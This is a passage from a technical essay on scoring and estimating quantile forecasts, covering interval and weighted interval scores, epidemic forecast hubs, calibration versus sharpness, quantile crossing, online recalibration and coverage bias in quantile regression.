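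Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, use this jump to show that the tail index isn't elicitable. Suppose some loss were strictly consistent for it. Reporting 0.5 would then have a lower expected loss than reporting 1 in the lighter population, and a higher one in the heavier population. The difference between the two expected losses is linear in the heavier population's share of a blend of the two, so the reports must have equal expected loss at some blend. But that blend has tail index 1, so strict consistency requires reporting 1 to have the lower expected loss.

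The same proof rules out the largest possible outcome, which is in effect the τ = 1 quantile that the pinball loss had to exclude.

Adding a second number, which worked for expected shortfall, doesn't help with the tail index. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that, under mild conditions, no finite list of well-behaved elicitable features determines it. Scoring the forecaster's whole distribution doesn't solve the problem either. A forecaster can blend a tiny share of a much heavier-tailed distribution into the true one, which changes the tail index completely but worsens the expected score by as little as they like.

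This matters less than it may seem, because people usually want a tail index only to estimate a very high quantile, which is elicitable. A realistic sample may still be too small to distinguish good forecasts of that quantile from bad ones.

### Forecasters who don't minimise expected loss

The incentive to report honestly depends on the forecaster caring only about the average loss. A forecaster who especially dislikes large losses will report a value other than the true quantile. Suppose the outcome is exponential with mean 1, so its 0.9 quantile is about 2.3, and the forecaster minimises the expected square of the pinball loss. The best report is then about 3.5, which covers 97% of outcomes, because a higher report reduces the large losses from rare large outcomes.

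Contests cause a bigger problem because most give prizes only to the top-ranked entrants, which tends to make people report more extreme probabilities than they believe. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) notes that this happens in real competitions as well as in theory, and that organisers rarely pay people according to their scores outside laboratory experiments.

With quantiles, the distortion can pull reports towards the middle of the distribution. Suppose two forecasters compete on a single outcome that both know is uniform between 0 and 10, and whoever has the lower pinball loss at τ = 0.9 wins. If one honestly reports the 0.9 quantile, 9, the other can report 8.9 and win whenever the outcome is below 8.91, an 89% chance. The first forecaster would then do better to report slightly less than 8.9, and so on. Undercutting stops helping only when both report 5, the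 median.

Scoring the contest over many outcomes weakens this incentive, because the undercutter has a higher expected loss and luck matters less as outcomes accumulate. Some incentive remains, since an entrant who is behind with a few outcomes left may be able to win only by gambling.

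## Reporting and scoring forecasts with several quantiles

A quantile at one level suits one pair of costs. A public health agency serves many people whose costs differ, so it needs forecasts at several levels. Suppose a forecaster reports these quantiles for next week's flu admissions in a region:

| Level | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 60 | 85 | 100 | 120 | 170 |

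Each number fixes one point on the forecaster's distribution function. Together they put 5% of the probability below 60, 20% between 60 and 85, 25% between 85 and 100, and so on. They don't determine how the probability is spread within each gap, or how far it extends below 60 and above 170.

Using more levels makes the gaps between them smaller. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected many teams' forecasts for the United States between 2020 and 2024, asked for 23 levels: 0.01, 0.025, every multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95, 0.975 and 0.99. Earlier influenza contests had asked for the probability of each of a fixed set of ranges. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains that sensible ranges are hard to choose in an outbreak whose numbers vary so much from place to place and week to week.

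Two quantiles whose levels are equally far from 0.5 form a central prediction interval. If α is the probability left outside the interval, its ends are the quantiles at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so the ends are the quantiles at levels 0.05 and 0.95. In the example, the 90% interval runs from 60 to 170 and the 50% interval from 85 to 120. The hub's 23 levels give a median and 11 intervals.

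### The interval score

Call the ends of the interval l and u. To score the interval, add the pinball loss of l at level α/2 to the pinball loss of u at level 1 − α/2:

- If y is between l and u, the losses are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y). Their sum is (α/2)(u − l).
- If y is below l, the losses are (1 − α/2)(l − y) and (α/2)(u − y). Their sum is (α/2)(u − l) + (l − y).
- If y is above u, the losses are (α/2)(y − l) and (1 − α/2)(y − u). Their sum is (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u).

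Multiplying the sum by 2/α gives the interval score:

(u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0).

The first term is the width of the interval, and the other two are penalties for outcomes below and above it. Each unit by which the outcome misses adds 20 to the score for a 90% interval and 4 for a 50% interval. All outcomes inside the interval get the same score.

The score is a sum of pinball losses, so a forecaster who wants the lowest expected score has the same reason to report honestly as before. Bracher and colleagues note that, of the available interval scores with this property, it is the only one that doesn't change when the same amount is added to the outcome and both ends of the interval. A forecast of next week's new deaths therefore gets the same score as the equivalent forecast of total deaths to date.

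### The weighted interval score

To score a median m and K intervals together, Bracher and colleagues weight each interval score by α/2 and the median's absolute error by ½:

weighted interval score = (½|y − m| + sum of (α/2) × interval score) / (K + ½).

The weight α/2 cancels the factor 2/α, so each interval contributes the sum of its two pinball losses. The term ½|y − m| is the pinball loss of the median. That makes 2K + 1 losses, and dividing their sum by K + ½ gives twice their average. The weighted interval score is therefore

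2 × the average pinball loss over all the reported levels.

Doubling the average pinball loss puts the score on the same scale as absolute error, so a forecaster who reports the same number at every level gets a score equal to that number's absolute error. Early drafts of the paper divided by K + 1 and gave the median's error twice the weight, so the score in those drafts was not exactly twice the average pinball loss. It helps to check which version was used before comparing published scores.

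Now suppose 180 people are admitted in the example:

| Part of the forecast | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 100 | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 50% interval, 85 to 120 | 35 + 4 × 60 = 275 | 0.25 | 68.75 |
| 90% interval, 60 to 170 | 110 + 20 × 10 = 310 | 0.05 | 15.5 |

The contributions add up to 124.25, and dividing by 2.5 gives a score of 49.7. The widths account for 5.7 of this, and penalties for forecasting too low account for the other 44.

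Compare a second forecaster with the same median but narrower intervals, 94 to 107 and 85 to 120:

| Forecaster | Outcome | From widths | From penalties | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide intervals | 110 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| Narrow intervals | 110 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Wide intervals | 180 | 5.7 | 44.0 | 49.7 |
| Narrow intervals | 180 | 2.0 | 69.2 | 71.2 |

The narrow intervals score 2.5 better in the ordinary week and 21.5 worse in the bad one. With only these two outcomes, the wide intervals would score better on average if more than about a tenth of weeks were bad.

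### The continuous ranked probability score

With more and more evenly spaced levels, the average pinball loss becomes an integral over all levels from 0 to 1. Twice this integral is the continuous ranked probability score, a standard score for a complete forecast distribution F:

∫ (F(θ) − 1{θ ≥ y})² dθ.

It measures the squared gap between the forecast's distribution function and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome.

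To see why the two are equal, recall that the pinball loss is a sum of simple pieces, one for each threshold θ. If q is the forecast at level τ, the piece is τ when q ≤ θ < y and 1 − τ when y ≤ θ < q. Take a threshold below y. The quantile at level τ is at or below θ for every τ up to F(θ), so integrating the pieces over levels gives

∫ from 0 to F(θ) of τ dτ = F(θ)²/2.

For a threshold θ at or above y, only levels τ above F(θ) contribute, and the integral of 1 − τ over them is (1 − F(θ))²/2. Integrating over all thresholds shows that the integral of the pinball loss over all levels is half the continuous ranked probability score.

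The weighted interval score approximates the continuous ranked probability score, but its value depends on the levels used. For a perfect forecast of an outcome uniform between 0 and 10, the expected continuous ranked probability score is 1.67. The expected weighted interval score is 1.68 with 99 evenly spaced levels and 1.48 with the hub's 23, because the hub's extra levels are in the tails, where a good forecast has small losses. Scores from different sets of levels are therefore not comparable. Rankings seem less sensitive to the choice of levels. Bracher and colleagues compared 26 models from the 2016–17 US influenza contest and found almost perfect agreement between the 23-level score and the continuous ranked probability score.

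The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the observed outcome, can rank forecasts differently from the weighted interval score. Bracher and colleagues consider two forecasts of hospital bed need, one with mean 60 and a narrower one with mean 80. If 190 beds turn out to be needed, the forecast with mean 60 has a slightly better logarithmic score because its longer tail gives 190 a higher probability. The forecast with mean 80 has the better weighted interval score, 87.8 against 103.9 (lower is better), because its quantiles are closer to 190. The weighted interval score is more useful here, since a hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds using the forecast with mean 80 and 118 using the other. The logarithmic score also can't be calculated from quantiles without assuming a shape for the tails.

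### Forecast hubs, competitions and economic forecasts

Epidemic forecasting probably relies on these scores more than any other field does. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the weighted interval score the field's de facto standard. FluSight, the influenza contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), uses the same 23 levels as the COVID-19 hub. In the 2024–25 season it covered forecasts of hospital admissions at three horizons in 53 places, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*. A full weekly submission therefore contained 3,657 numbers. The number of teams rose from 26 in 2022–23 to 30 in 2024–25, according to *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*. Europe has had its own hub, RespiCast, since 2023, covering 26 countries. *Performance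 evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) applies the same score to the hub's first two winters.

Average scores depend heavily on large states and weeks with high counts, where errors are largest. Bracher and colleagues defend this, because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse mistake than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. To compare models, the hubs usually divide a model's average score by that of a simple baseline. This ratio is called the relative weighted interval score, and a value below 1 means the model beat the baseline.

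Good results in one season don't guarantee good results in the next. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no type of model was consistently the best, but ensembles, which combine several models' forecasts, did better overall. The model in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) ranked 20th of 27 in 2023–24, with a relative score of 1.10. Its developers then revised it, and it was among the top models in 2024–25.

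Forecasting competitions in other fields use close relatives of the score. The 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition averaged the pinball loss over the 99 percentiles, and this average is half the weighted interval score. The M4 competition of 2018 used a scaled interval score, and M5, on retail sales, used a scaled pinball loss for the median and four intervals. Scaling allows averaging over products that sell in very different quantities. The average pinball loss is also used as a training objective. For example, Amazon's Chronos-2 (2025), a general-purpose model for forecasting time series, was trained to minimise the loss at many levels at once.

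Economists are often most interested in quantiles far from the median, because these describe the risk of a bad outcome. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, forecast the next month's change in the US unemployment rate from 130 economic and financial indicators. Their benchmark was the quantile of past changes, without using the indicators. They used forecasts for 1980 to 1999 to decide how strongly to shrink the model's coefficients towards zero, which limits how closely the model can fit noise, and then tested the model on later data.

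At level 0.95, the degree of shrinkage that had worked best before 2000 gave a loss on later data 17% lower than the benchmark's. Slightly less shrinkage would have made the loss 29% lower, and no shrinkage made it 30% higher. At level 0.05, shrinkage chosen the same way reduced the loss by only 0.1%. The indicators therefore helped predict the risk of a sharp rise in unemployment, but not the chance of a sharp fall.

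### Low loss is not the same as calibration

A quantile forecast can be calibrated but useless. Suppose demand is uniform between 0 and 10, and a forecaster gives the 0.9 quantile as 1,000 on nine days out of ten and 0 on the tenth, regardless of conditions. The forecast's coverage is exactly 90%, but its expected pinball loss is 90, which is 200 times the expected loss from forecasting the true quantile, 9.

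A more realistic example is a forecaster who gives the same interval for flu admissions in July and January, based on the distribution over the whole year. The coverage is right only on average, as with the earlier forecaster who always said 18. The summer forecasts also lack sharpness, which means how concentrated a forecast is. Gneiting and Raftery's widely used principle is to make forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. The pinball loss depends on both calibration and sharpness, so a forecaster can score well while falling short on one of them.

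Results from FluSight in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, averaged over two seasons, include several examples:

| Model | Weighted interval score | Average absolute error | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | 31.9 | 47.3 | 40% | 85% |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 33.4 | 45.3 | 33% | 70% |
| Linear pool | 34.4 | 52.4 | 57% | 96% |
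| UMass-trends_ensemble | 38.6 | 57.2 | 67% | 92% |

MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH had the second-best score, but its 95% intervals missed 30% of outcomes instead of the intended 5%. The linear pool, an ensemble that averages the models' probabilities, scored only 3% worse, and its 95% intervals covered 96% of outcomes. MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH scored well because its central forecasts were more accurate.

The weighted interval score depends mostly on the middle of the distribution. For a perfect forecast of a uniform outcome, the two endpoints of the 95% interval contribute only about 1.4% of the hub's 23-level score. A hospital that plans around the 95% interval should therefore check that interval's coverage separately, and would probably do better with the linear pool.

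A model can also score well with intervals that are too wide. Bracher and colleagues compared two influenza models over the 2016–17 season, whose weighted interval scores averaged 0.25 and 0.35 (lower is better). The better-scoring model's 80% intervals covered every outcome, while the other's covered 88%.

Chung, Char and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Pinball Loss*, argue that the pinball loss strikes an arbitrary balance between calibration and sharpness, and that this is a serious problem for training as well as evaluation because flexible models heavily favour sharpness. They prove that for any model calibrated on a given dataset, another model has a lower pinball loss on that dataset at every quantile level but worse calibration.

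If every case has different predictors, a flexible enough model can memorise the data and forecast the recorded outcome at every level. Its loss on that data is zero, and its coverage is 100% at every level, including 0.05, because every outcome is at or below its forecast.

The proof that quantiles minimise the expected loss is about the population, and their result is about a finite dataset, so the two are consistent. But Chung and colleagues also found the problem on test data in a simulation, where a neural network's pinball loss kept falling during training while its calibration got worse, and its intervals ended up narrower than the true noise.

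"Beyond Pinball Loss" proposes several alternatives to training on the pinball loss. One is a loss with separate terms for calibration and sharpness, with a weight that the user chooses. Another method predicts the mean, estimates quantiles of the errors among cases with similar predictors, and then fits a model to those estimates. On each of eight standard datasets, this second method had a smaller average gap between stated and observed coverage than a neural network trained on the pinball loss. The gaps ranged from 1.6 to 6.8 percentage points for the method and from 2.6 to 9.8 for the network. Ten datasets from a nuclear fusion experiment had too many predictors for the second method. On those, the pinball network always gave the sharpest forecasts, but it was the best calibrated on only one.

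Two of their other results suggest that the loss is less to blame than the title implies. The method with the best calibration also had the lowest pinball loss on test data for the eight standard datasets, so the loss ranked the methods sensibly on new data. The pinball network's calibration also improved on seven of the eight datasets when each training step used cases with similar predictors instead of a random selection.

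Their interval-score loss also did better than the pinball network on seven of the eight. The interval score is a reweighted sum of pinball losses, so it has the same population minimiser. The improvement must therefore come from the weights or the training procedure. The main difficulty seems to be minimising the loss on a limited sample, which the next section covers.

### When quantiles cross

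The true 0.9 quantile can't be below the true median, but estimates fitted separately can be, which is called quantile crossing. For example, if the fitted median is 5 + 2x and the fitted 0.9 quantile is 10 + x, the fitted median is higher whenever x is above 5. Crossed quantiles don't describe any probability distribution, and an interval between them can have its lower end above its upper end.

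The simplest remedy is to sort the forecasts, and it always reduces the total pinball loss. Suppose the forecast is a at level τ₁ and b at a higher level τ₂, but a is greater than b. Swapping them reduces the sum of the two losses by

(τ₂ − τ₁)(a − b),

whatever the outcome. If the forecasts are 12 at level 0.8 and 10 at level 0.9, swapping them saves 0.2. With an outcome of 20, the total falls from 15.4 to 15.2, and with an outcome of 5, from 1.9 to 1.7.

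Another option is isotonic regression, which replaces the forecasts with the closest set in the right order. It would change 12 and 10 to 11 and 11. Both remedies work with any model's forecasts. A third approach constrains the fitting so that the model can't produce crossed quantiles.

Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network*, build the ordering of the quantiles into a neural network. One part of the network predicts the average of the quantiles, and another predicts the gaps between neighbouring quantiles. A final function makes every gap positive, so training cannot change the order. If the average of three quantiles is 10 and the gaps are 2 and 5, the quantiles must be 7, 9 and 14. The researchers advise against a final function that can return zero, because two different quantiles could then have the same value.

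### Correcting coverage over time

These remedies all put the quantiles in the right order, but none of them corrects the coverage. When outcomes keep arriving, a forecaster can correct the coverage along the way. The quantile tracker, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani introduced in 2023, adds an offset to an existing forecast and adjusts it after each outcome. At level 0.9 with step size η, it raises the offset by 0.9η if the outcome was above the forecast and lowers it by 0.1η if not. These adjustments cancel out when there are nine covered outcomes for every miss.

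Each adjustment is a small step down the slope of the pinball loss, 1{y ≤ t} − τ. Adding up the adjustments over T outcomes gives

average coverage − τ = (first offset − last offset)/(ηT).

If the original forecast is never off by more than R, the offset stays bounded. When the offset is above R, the forecast covers every outcome and the offset falls, and when it is below −R, the forecast misses every outcome and the offset rises. The right-hand side therefore shrinks to zero as T grows. With a first offset of zero, R = 50 and η = 5, the coverage error after 200 outcomes is at most 5.5 percentage points. The argument doesn't involve probability, so it holds even if the process changes or an adversary chooses the outcomes. "Calibrated" here means that the observed proportion of covered outcomes approaches the level in the long run.

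Quantile forecasts can cross when a forecaster runs a separate tracker at each level. Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, ran separate trackers on 15 teams' forecasts of weekly Covid-19 deaths in 50 states. At least two of the 23 quantiles crossed in 87% of weeks on average. Sorting the forecasts or applying isotonic regression afterwards fixes the order, but Ding and colleagues prove that either step can ruin the long-run coverage. This is because the trackers adjust to whether their own forecasts covered the outcome, while the user sees the corrected forecasts.

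Their solution, the multi-level quantile tracker, keeps a hidden set of offsets, which may produce crossed quantiles. For each new outcome, it works as follows:

1. Add the hidden offsets to the original forecasts.
2. Apply isotonic regression and publish the result.
3. When the outcome arrives, adjust each hidden offset according to whether the published forecast covered it.

Because the adjustments now depend on the published forecasts, the formula for average coverage applies to those forecasts. Ding and colleagues prove that the hidden offsets grow slowly enough for the coverage error to shrink to zero at every level. They also prove that, with a suitable step size, the average pinball loss is at most slightly higher than with the best fixed offsets chosen in hindsight. Setting every offset to zero leaves the forecasts unchanged, so in the long run the method's average loss can't be much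 higher than that of the original forecasts.

Coverage may take very many outcomes to approach its target levels, though. Their bound on the coverage error depends on the square of the number of levels and on how close the most extreme level is to 0 or 1. With the hub's 23 levels and forecast errors of up to 10 times the step size, the bound falls below 1 only after about a million outcomes. A coverage error can never exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about an epidemic that lasts 100 weeks.

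The experiments are better evidence for samples of realistic size. The Covid-19 forecasts covered between 68 and 152 weeks. The method reduced the calibration error of all 15 teams at every horizon from one to four weeks, in most cases to nearly zero. The pinball loss changed little and often fell slightly.

Ding and colleagues also tested it on 2018 day-ahead forecasts of power output at 264 wind sites and 226 proposed solar sites in Texas. The original wind forecasts were generally too high, and the solar intervals were too narrow. Recalibration brought coverage close to the stated levels in both cases and often substantially reduced the solar forecasts' pinball loss.

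The method corrects only average coverage over time, so errors in different seasons can still cancel out. Ding and colleagues leave calibration that depends on the forecast itself to future work.

### Does an interval capture the uncertainty?

In the blog post *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, Recht (October 2026) objects to treating intervals as the standard way to report uncertainty. Recht was responding to the economist Charles Manski, who has urged government forecasters to publish quantiles. For example, Manski suggested that the US Congressional Budget Office could have given the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles of possible outcomes of a 2017 health-care bill.

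Recht's first complaint is that the probability attached to an interval depends on a chain of modelling choices that nobody can verify. An interval can't include the uncertainty about those choices, and a sensible engineer would double its width. His second is that it is unclear how an interval should change a decision outside forecasting contests. A chance of rain helps people decide whether to take an umbrella, but it is harder to see what a government should do differently if growth will be between 0% and 7%. Recht thinks people mostly want to know what to do if the forecaster's whole account is wrong, and that only a couple of the sources of uncertainty on Manski's list can be quantified.

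Epidemic forecasting gives some support to this view. In August 2025 the CDC published its expectations for the coming respiratory disease season. Its later review, the *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, found that the overall peak was within the expected range but that the individual diseases had not behaved as the CDC's experts expected. Someone who checked only the range would have counted the forecast as a success. Gerding and colleagues reviewed studies of infectious disease forecasting and found no explicit connection between how researchers scored a forecast and how anyone had used it.

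The best reply to the first complaint is that some intervals don't depend on the modelling choices being right. The multi-level tracker needs only bounded errors. It widens intervals that turn out to be too narrow, as Recht's engineer does, but it learns from past misses how much to widen them. Ding and colleagues give the example of a retailer who always stocks up to a calibrated 0.95 quantile of weekly demand. In the long run, the retailer runs out in at most 5% of weeks, however wrong the original model is.

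The costs of a decision can determine the quantile level directly, as in the newsvendor problem. When the decision has a different form, Gerding and colleagues recommend deriving a score from it, as they did for dividing scarce supplies among states.

These replies are convincing for decisions that recur often and have quick feedback, such as stocking shops, running a power grid or staffing hospitals. They don't help much with the health-care bill, which would pass only once and so leave no run of similar outcomes to correct the coverage with. A policy also changes the outcome being forecast, whereas Gerding and colleagues assume that the decision has no effect on need, which is why they exclude vaccines. Recht's objection still holds for one-off policies, and a forecaster would do well to publish the interval together with the main ways the model could fail.

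## Estimating quantiles from a finite sample

In practice the true distribution is unknown, so a forecaster minimises the average loss over n observations instead of the expected loss. The theorem still applies because it holds for any distribution, including the one that gives each observation a probability of 1/n. The distribution function of that distribution, F_n(t), is the proportion of observations at or below t. The average loss therefore has slope F_n(t) − τ, and a τ-quantile of the sample minimises it.

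### Sample quantiles

With 20 distinct observations and τ = 0.9, the average loss has slope 17/20 − 0.9 = −0.05 between the 17th and 18th smallest values, zero between the 18th and 19th, and 0.05 between the 19th and 20th. Every number from the 18th value to the 19th is therefore a minimiser. With n = 25 distinct observations, nτ is 22.5, and the only minimiser is the 23rd smallest value. In general, the k-th smallest value, called the k-th order statistic, is a minimiser when k is nτ rounded up.

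The k-th smallest of n sampled values has an expected coverage of k/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. If we draw a new outcome from the same distribution, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among the combined values. It falls below the k-th smallest of the original values exactly when its rank is k or less.

In the example, the 18th of 20 values has an expected coverage of 18/21 = 0.857, and the 19th has 19/21 = 0.905. The average of the two is 0.881. Whenever nτ is a whole number, this average is

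τ − (τ − ½)/(n + 1),

so above the median, sample quantiles tend to cover slightly too little. An analyst who wants an expected coverage of at least τ should use the rank (n + 1)τ, rounded up, which is 19 here.

### The counting property

With predictors there is no single ranking of the observations, but a version of the rank rule survives. Suppose a linear model has p coefficients, including a constant, and let N be the number of observations strictly below the fitted line or plane, so that their residuals are negative. Koenker shows that at the minimum

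N/n ≤ τ ≤ (N + p)/n.

In the proof, we move the whole fit up or down by a small amount h. Let Z be the number of observations exactly on the fit.

1. Moving the fit up adds (1 − τ)h to the loss of each of the N + Z observations at or below it, and saves τh on each of the others. At the minimum the total can't fall, so N + Z is at least nτ.
2. Moving the fit down saves (1 − τ)h on each of the N observations strictly below it, and adds τh for each of the others. The total can't fall here either, so N is at most nτ.
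3. Unless the data contain special patterns such as ties, no fit with p coefficients passes through more than p observations, so Z is at most p.

With 300 observations, 30 predictors plus an intercept (p = 31) and τ = 0.9, the number of observations strictly below the fit, N, must be between 239 and 270. At least 90% of the observations are at or below the fit however poor the model is, so coverage on the training data is no evidence that a model is calibrated.

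The same condition says that the observations' pulls on the fit add up to zero at the minimum. Each observation above the fit pulls it up with strength τ, and each one below pulls it down with strength 1 − τ. An observation exactly on the fit can have any pull from −(1 − τ) to τ. For the five draws 2, 3, 3, 7 and 8 at τ = 0.85, the minimiser is 8. The four lower values each have a pull of −0.15, so the 8 must have a pull of +0.6.

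### How precise the estimate is

The number of observations at or below the true quantile q varies from sample to sample. If F has no jumps, the proportion F_n(q) averages τ, with variance τ(1 − τ)/n, like the proportion of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Suppose τ = 0.9 and only 87% of the sample falls at or below q. The sample quantile then has to be above q by enough to take in another 3% of the observations, which is a distance of about 0.03/f(q). In general,

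sample quantile − q ≈ (τ − F_n(q))/f(q),

which gives the standard deviation quoted earlier for sample quantiles used as labels. Its square, the variance, is about

τ(1 − τ)/(n f(q)²).

This large-sample result requires a continuous density that is above zero at q. For 100 draws from a standard normal distribution, the standard deviation is 0.125 for the sample median and 0.171 for the sample 0.9 quantile, compared with 0.1 for the sample mean. Halving any of these standard deviations takes four times as much data.

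The estimated quantile is less precise where the density of outcomes is low. In the earlier example, the 0.9 quantile is 20 and the density there is 0.001, so even with 10,000 observations the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.003/0.001 = 3.

Coverage is much easier to get right than the quantile itself. A small error in the quantile changes coverage by f(q) times the error, so the density cancels and the standard deviation of the coverage is about √(τ(1 − τ)/n). At τ = 0.9 and n = 100, this is 3 percentage points for any smooth distribution. The average excess loss is about τ(1 − τ)/(2n f(q)), by the quadratic approximation from the proof. For the normal example it is 0.0026, or 1.5% of the lowest possible loss.

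The simplest regression compares two groups, such as treated and untreated patients. Koenker notes that quantile regression then splits into two separate problems, whose solutions are the groups' sample quantiles, and that the variance of the estimated difference is the sum of the two quantiles' variances. In the example of noisy outcomes, the true 0.9 quantiles of the two normal groups are 1.28 apart. With 100 people sampled from each group, the estimated quantiles have standard deviations of 0.171 and 0.342, so their difference has a standard deviation of 0.38, and the study could estimate the true difference only roughly. Computing a standard error from real data also requires estimating the densities at the quantiles, and Koenker reports that there is an extensive literature on how to do this.

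### From a low loss to an accurate quantile

More flexible models have no such simple variance formula, but researchers can often show that their excess loss is small. As mentioned earlier, Steinwart and Christmann then limit the error in the quantile to a constant times the square root of the excess loss. Their inequality needs two conditions:

- The outcomes and the forecasts lie in a bounded range, which we can rescale to run from −1 to 1.
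- At each x, there is enough probability close to the quantile. For some width a and some rate b, the probability within a distance s of the quantile is at least bs on each side, for every s up to a.

Write γ for ab. If the same γ works at every x, then

root-mean-square error in the quantile ≤ 2√(excess loss/γ).

The range has to be bounded because, far from the quantile, the excess loss grows only in proportion to the error, so its square root would be too small to limit the error there. If γ varies with x, a weaker version of the result still limits the average absolute error, with the average of 1/γ replacing 1/γ.

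The constant 2/√γ gets larger towards the tails, because γ can't exceed the probability above the quantile. It is at least 6.3 at τ = 0.9 and at least 20 at τ = 0.99. For an outcome uniform between −1 and 1, γ is 0.1 at τ = 0.9, so an excess loss of 0.0001 gives an error bound of 0.063, while the actual error is 0.02.

A companion result bounds the noise in comparing the loss of a forecast with that of the true quantile. For any one outcome, the two losses differ by at most the distance between the forecast and the quantile, so the average squared difference is at most 4/γ times the excess loss. The noise therefore shrinks as the forecast approaches the true quantile, and a model can learn faster than bounds that ignore this would imply. Steinwart and Christmann used this result to show that support vector machines, flexible models with a penalty on complexity, learn quantiles at the best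 possible rate under standard smoothness conditions.

### Why fitted quantiles cover too little

These results limit the size of the errors but don't reveal their direction. Bai and colleagues worked out the direction for a linear model that has the right form. The predictors are independent standard normal variables, and the outcome is a linear function of them plus independent noise with a smooth density. For τ above 0.5, when n and d are both large and d/n is small, the coverage on new cases is about

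τ − (τ − ½)d/n.

With ten observations per predictor and τ = 0.9, the fitted quantile's coverage is 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.86. The formula doesn't depend on the noise distribution. Similarly, fitted low quantiles tend to be too high, so a fitted 90% interval tends to be too narrow at both ends.

Most of the shortfall usually comes from errors in the slopes, which make the forecast too high for some cases and too low for others. Above the median, a forecast that is too low loses more coverage than one that is too high by the same amount gains, because the outcome density typically falls as we move away from the median. With standard normal noise and d/n = 0.1, a typical slope error shifts a 90th percentile forecast by about 0.54. A forecast that is 0.54 too high covers 96.6% of outcomes and one that is 0.54 too low covers 77.1%, for an average of 86.8%.

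The error in the constant can go either way. These are the contributions to coverage in percentage points at τ = 0.9 and d/n = 0.1, from the leading terms of Bai and colleagues' formulas:

| Shape of the noise near the quantile | From the slopes | From the constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −3.3 | −0.7 | −4.0 |
| Exponential | −4.5 | +0.5 | −4.0 |

Slope errors provably reduce coverage for any estimation method, not only for minimising the pinball loss, if the constant is known, τ is above 0.75, the predictors are symmetric, and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. These errors come from limited data, so a better optimiser wouldn't help.

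A rough count using the pulls gives the same formula. It relies on a result from *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025). If we drop one observation and refit the model, then under mild conditions the new fit covers the dropped outcome when the observation's pull in the original fit was negative, and doesn't when the pull was positive. In the example of five draws, the 8 had a positive pull. Without it, the 0.85 quantile is 7, so the new fit doesn't cover the 8.

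Now suppose the best fit passes through p observations. When d/n is small, their pulls should be spread roughly evenly between −(1 − τ) and τ, so they average τ − ½. For the pulls to add up to zero, N must be nτ − p/2. A share 1 − τ of the p observations on the fit have negative pulls and would be covered if left out. The covered proportion is therefore

(nτ − p/2 + (1 − τ)p)/n = τ − (τ − ½)p/n.

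With 300 observations and 31 coefficients, the formula gives 86% coverage. However, 95% of the training observations are at or below the fit, because the 31 that lie exactly on it count as covered. With p = 1, the formula gives nearly the same shortfall as the plain sample quantile, so each extra coefficient reduces coverage by about as much as the first.

The shortfall is larger for more flexible models. When a linear model has many more predictors than observations, it can fit every observation exactly, so its average loss on them is zero at every level. Bai and colleagues show that if the noise is symmetric around zero, gradient descent started from zero then produces a fit whose coverage on new cases is close to 0.5, whatever the level.

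They also trained models at τ = 0.9 on six real datasets. Two of them show the pattern:

| Model | Coverage, crime rates (n = 1,599, d = 100) | Coverage, medical spending (n = 14,032, d = 139) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.6% | 90.1% |
| Neural network, 64 units per layer | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| Neural network, 512 units per layer | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| The 512-unit network, only the last layer trained | 87.9% | 89.6% |

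For linear models on real data, the formula seems to underestimate coverage. On a reduced version of the medical data with d/n = 0.2, it predicts 82% coverage, but Bai and colleagues measured about 87%. They got almost the same figure after replacing the outcomes with simulated ones from a true linear model, so a wrong model form can't explain the gap. The gap may arise because the predictors in the medical data are far from independent normal variables.

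### Correcting the fit

Gibbs and colleagues simulated the linear case with 300 observations, τ = 0.9, normal predictors and normal noise. They ran 100 simulations for each number of predictors and measured the miss rate, which should be 10%, on 2,000 new cases. The miss rate was on target with one predictor, visibly too high with 15 and 30, and more than double the target with 90. Bai and colleagues' formula gives 12%, 14% and 22% for 15, 30 and 90 predictors.

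An obvious correction is to fit at a higher level. Setting the coverage formula equal to τ and solving for the level gives

adjusted level = (τ − d/2n)/(1 − d/n).

At τ = 0.9 and d/n = 0.1, this is 0.85/0.9 = 0.944. Gibbs and colleagues print the formula with 1 − d/2n as the denominator, which gives 0.895. That must be a mistake, since fitting at a level below 0.9 would reduce the coverage further.

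The formula depends on the linear model, so they propose three corrections that don't:

- **Adjusting the level.** Choose the level at which the leave-one-out coverage, the proportion of observations covered when each is left out of the fit in turn, equals τ.
- **Adding a constant.** Fix the constant in the model, fit only the slopes, and choose the constant that gives the right leave-one-out coverage.
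- **Thresholding the pull.** Add the new case to the data with a guessed outcome and refit. The forecast is the highest guess whose pull stays below a threshold, which is the τ-quantile of the pulls in the original fit.

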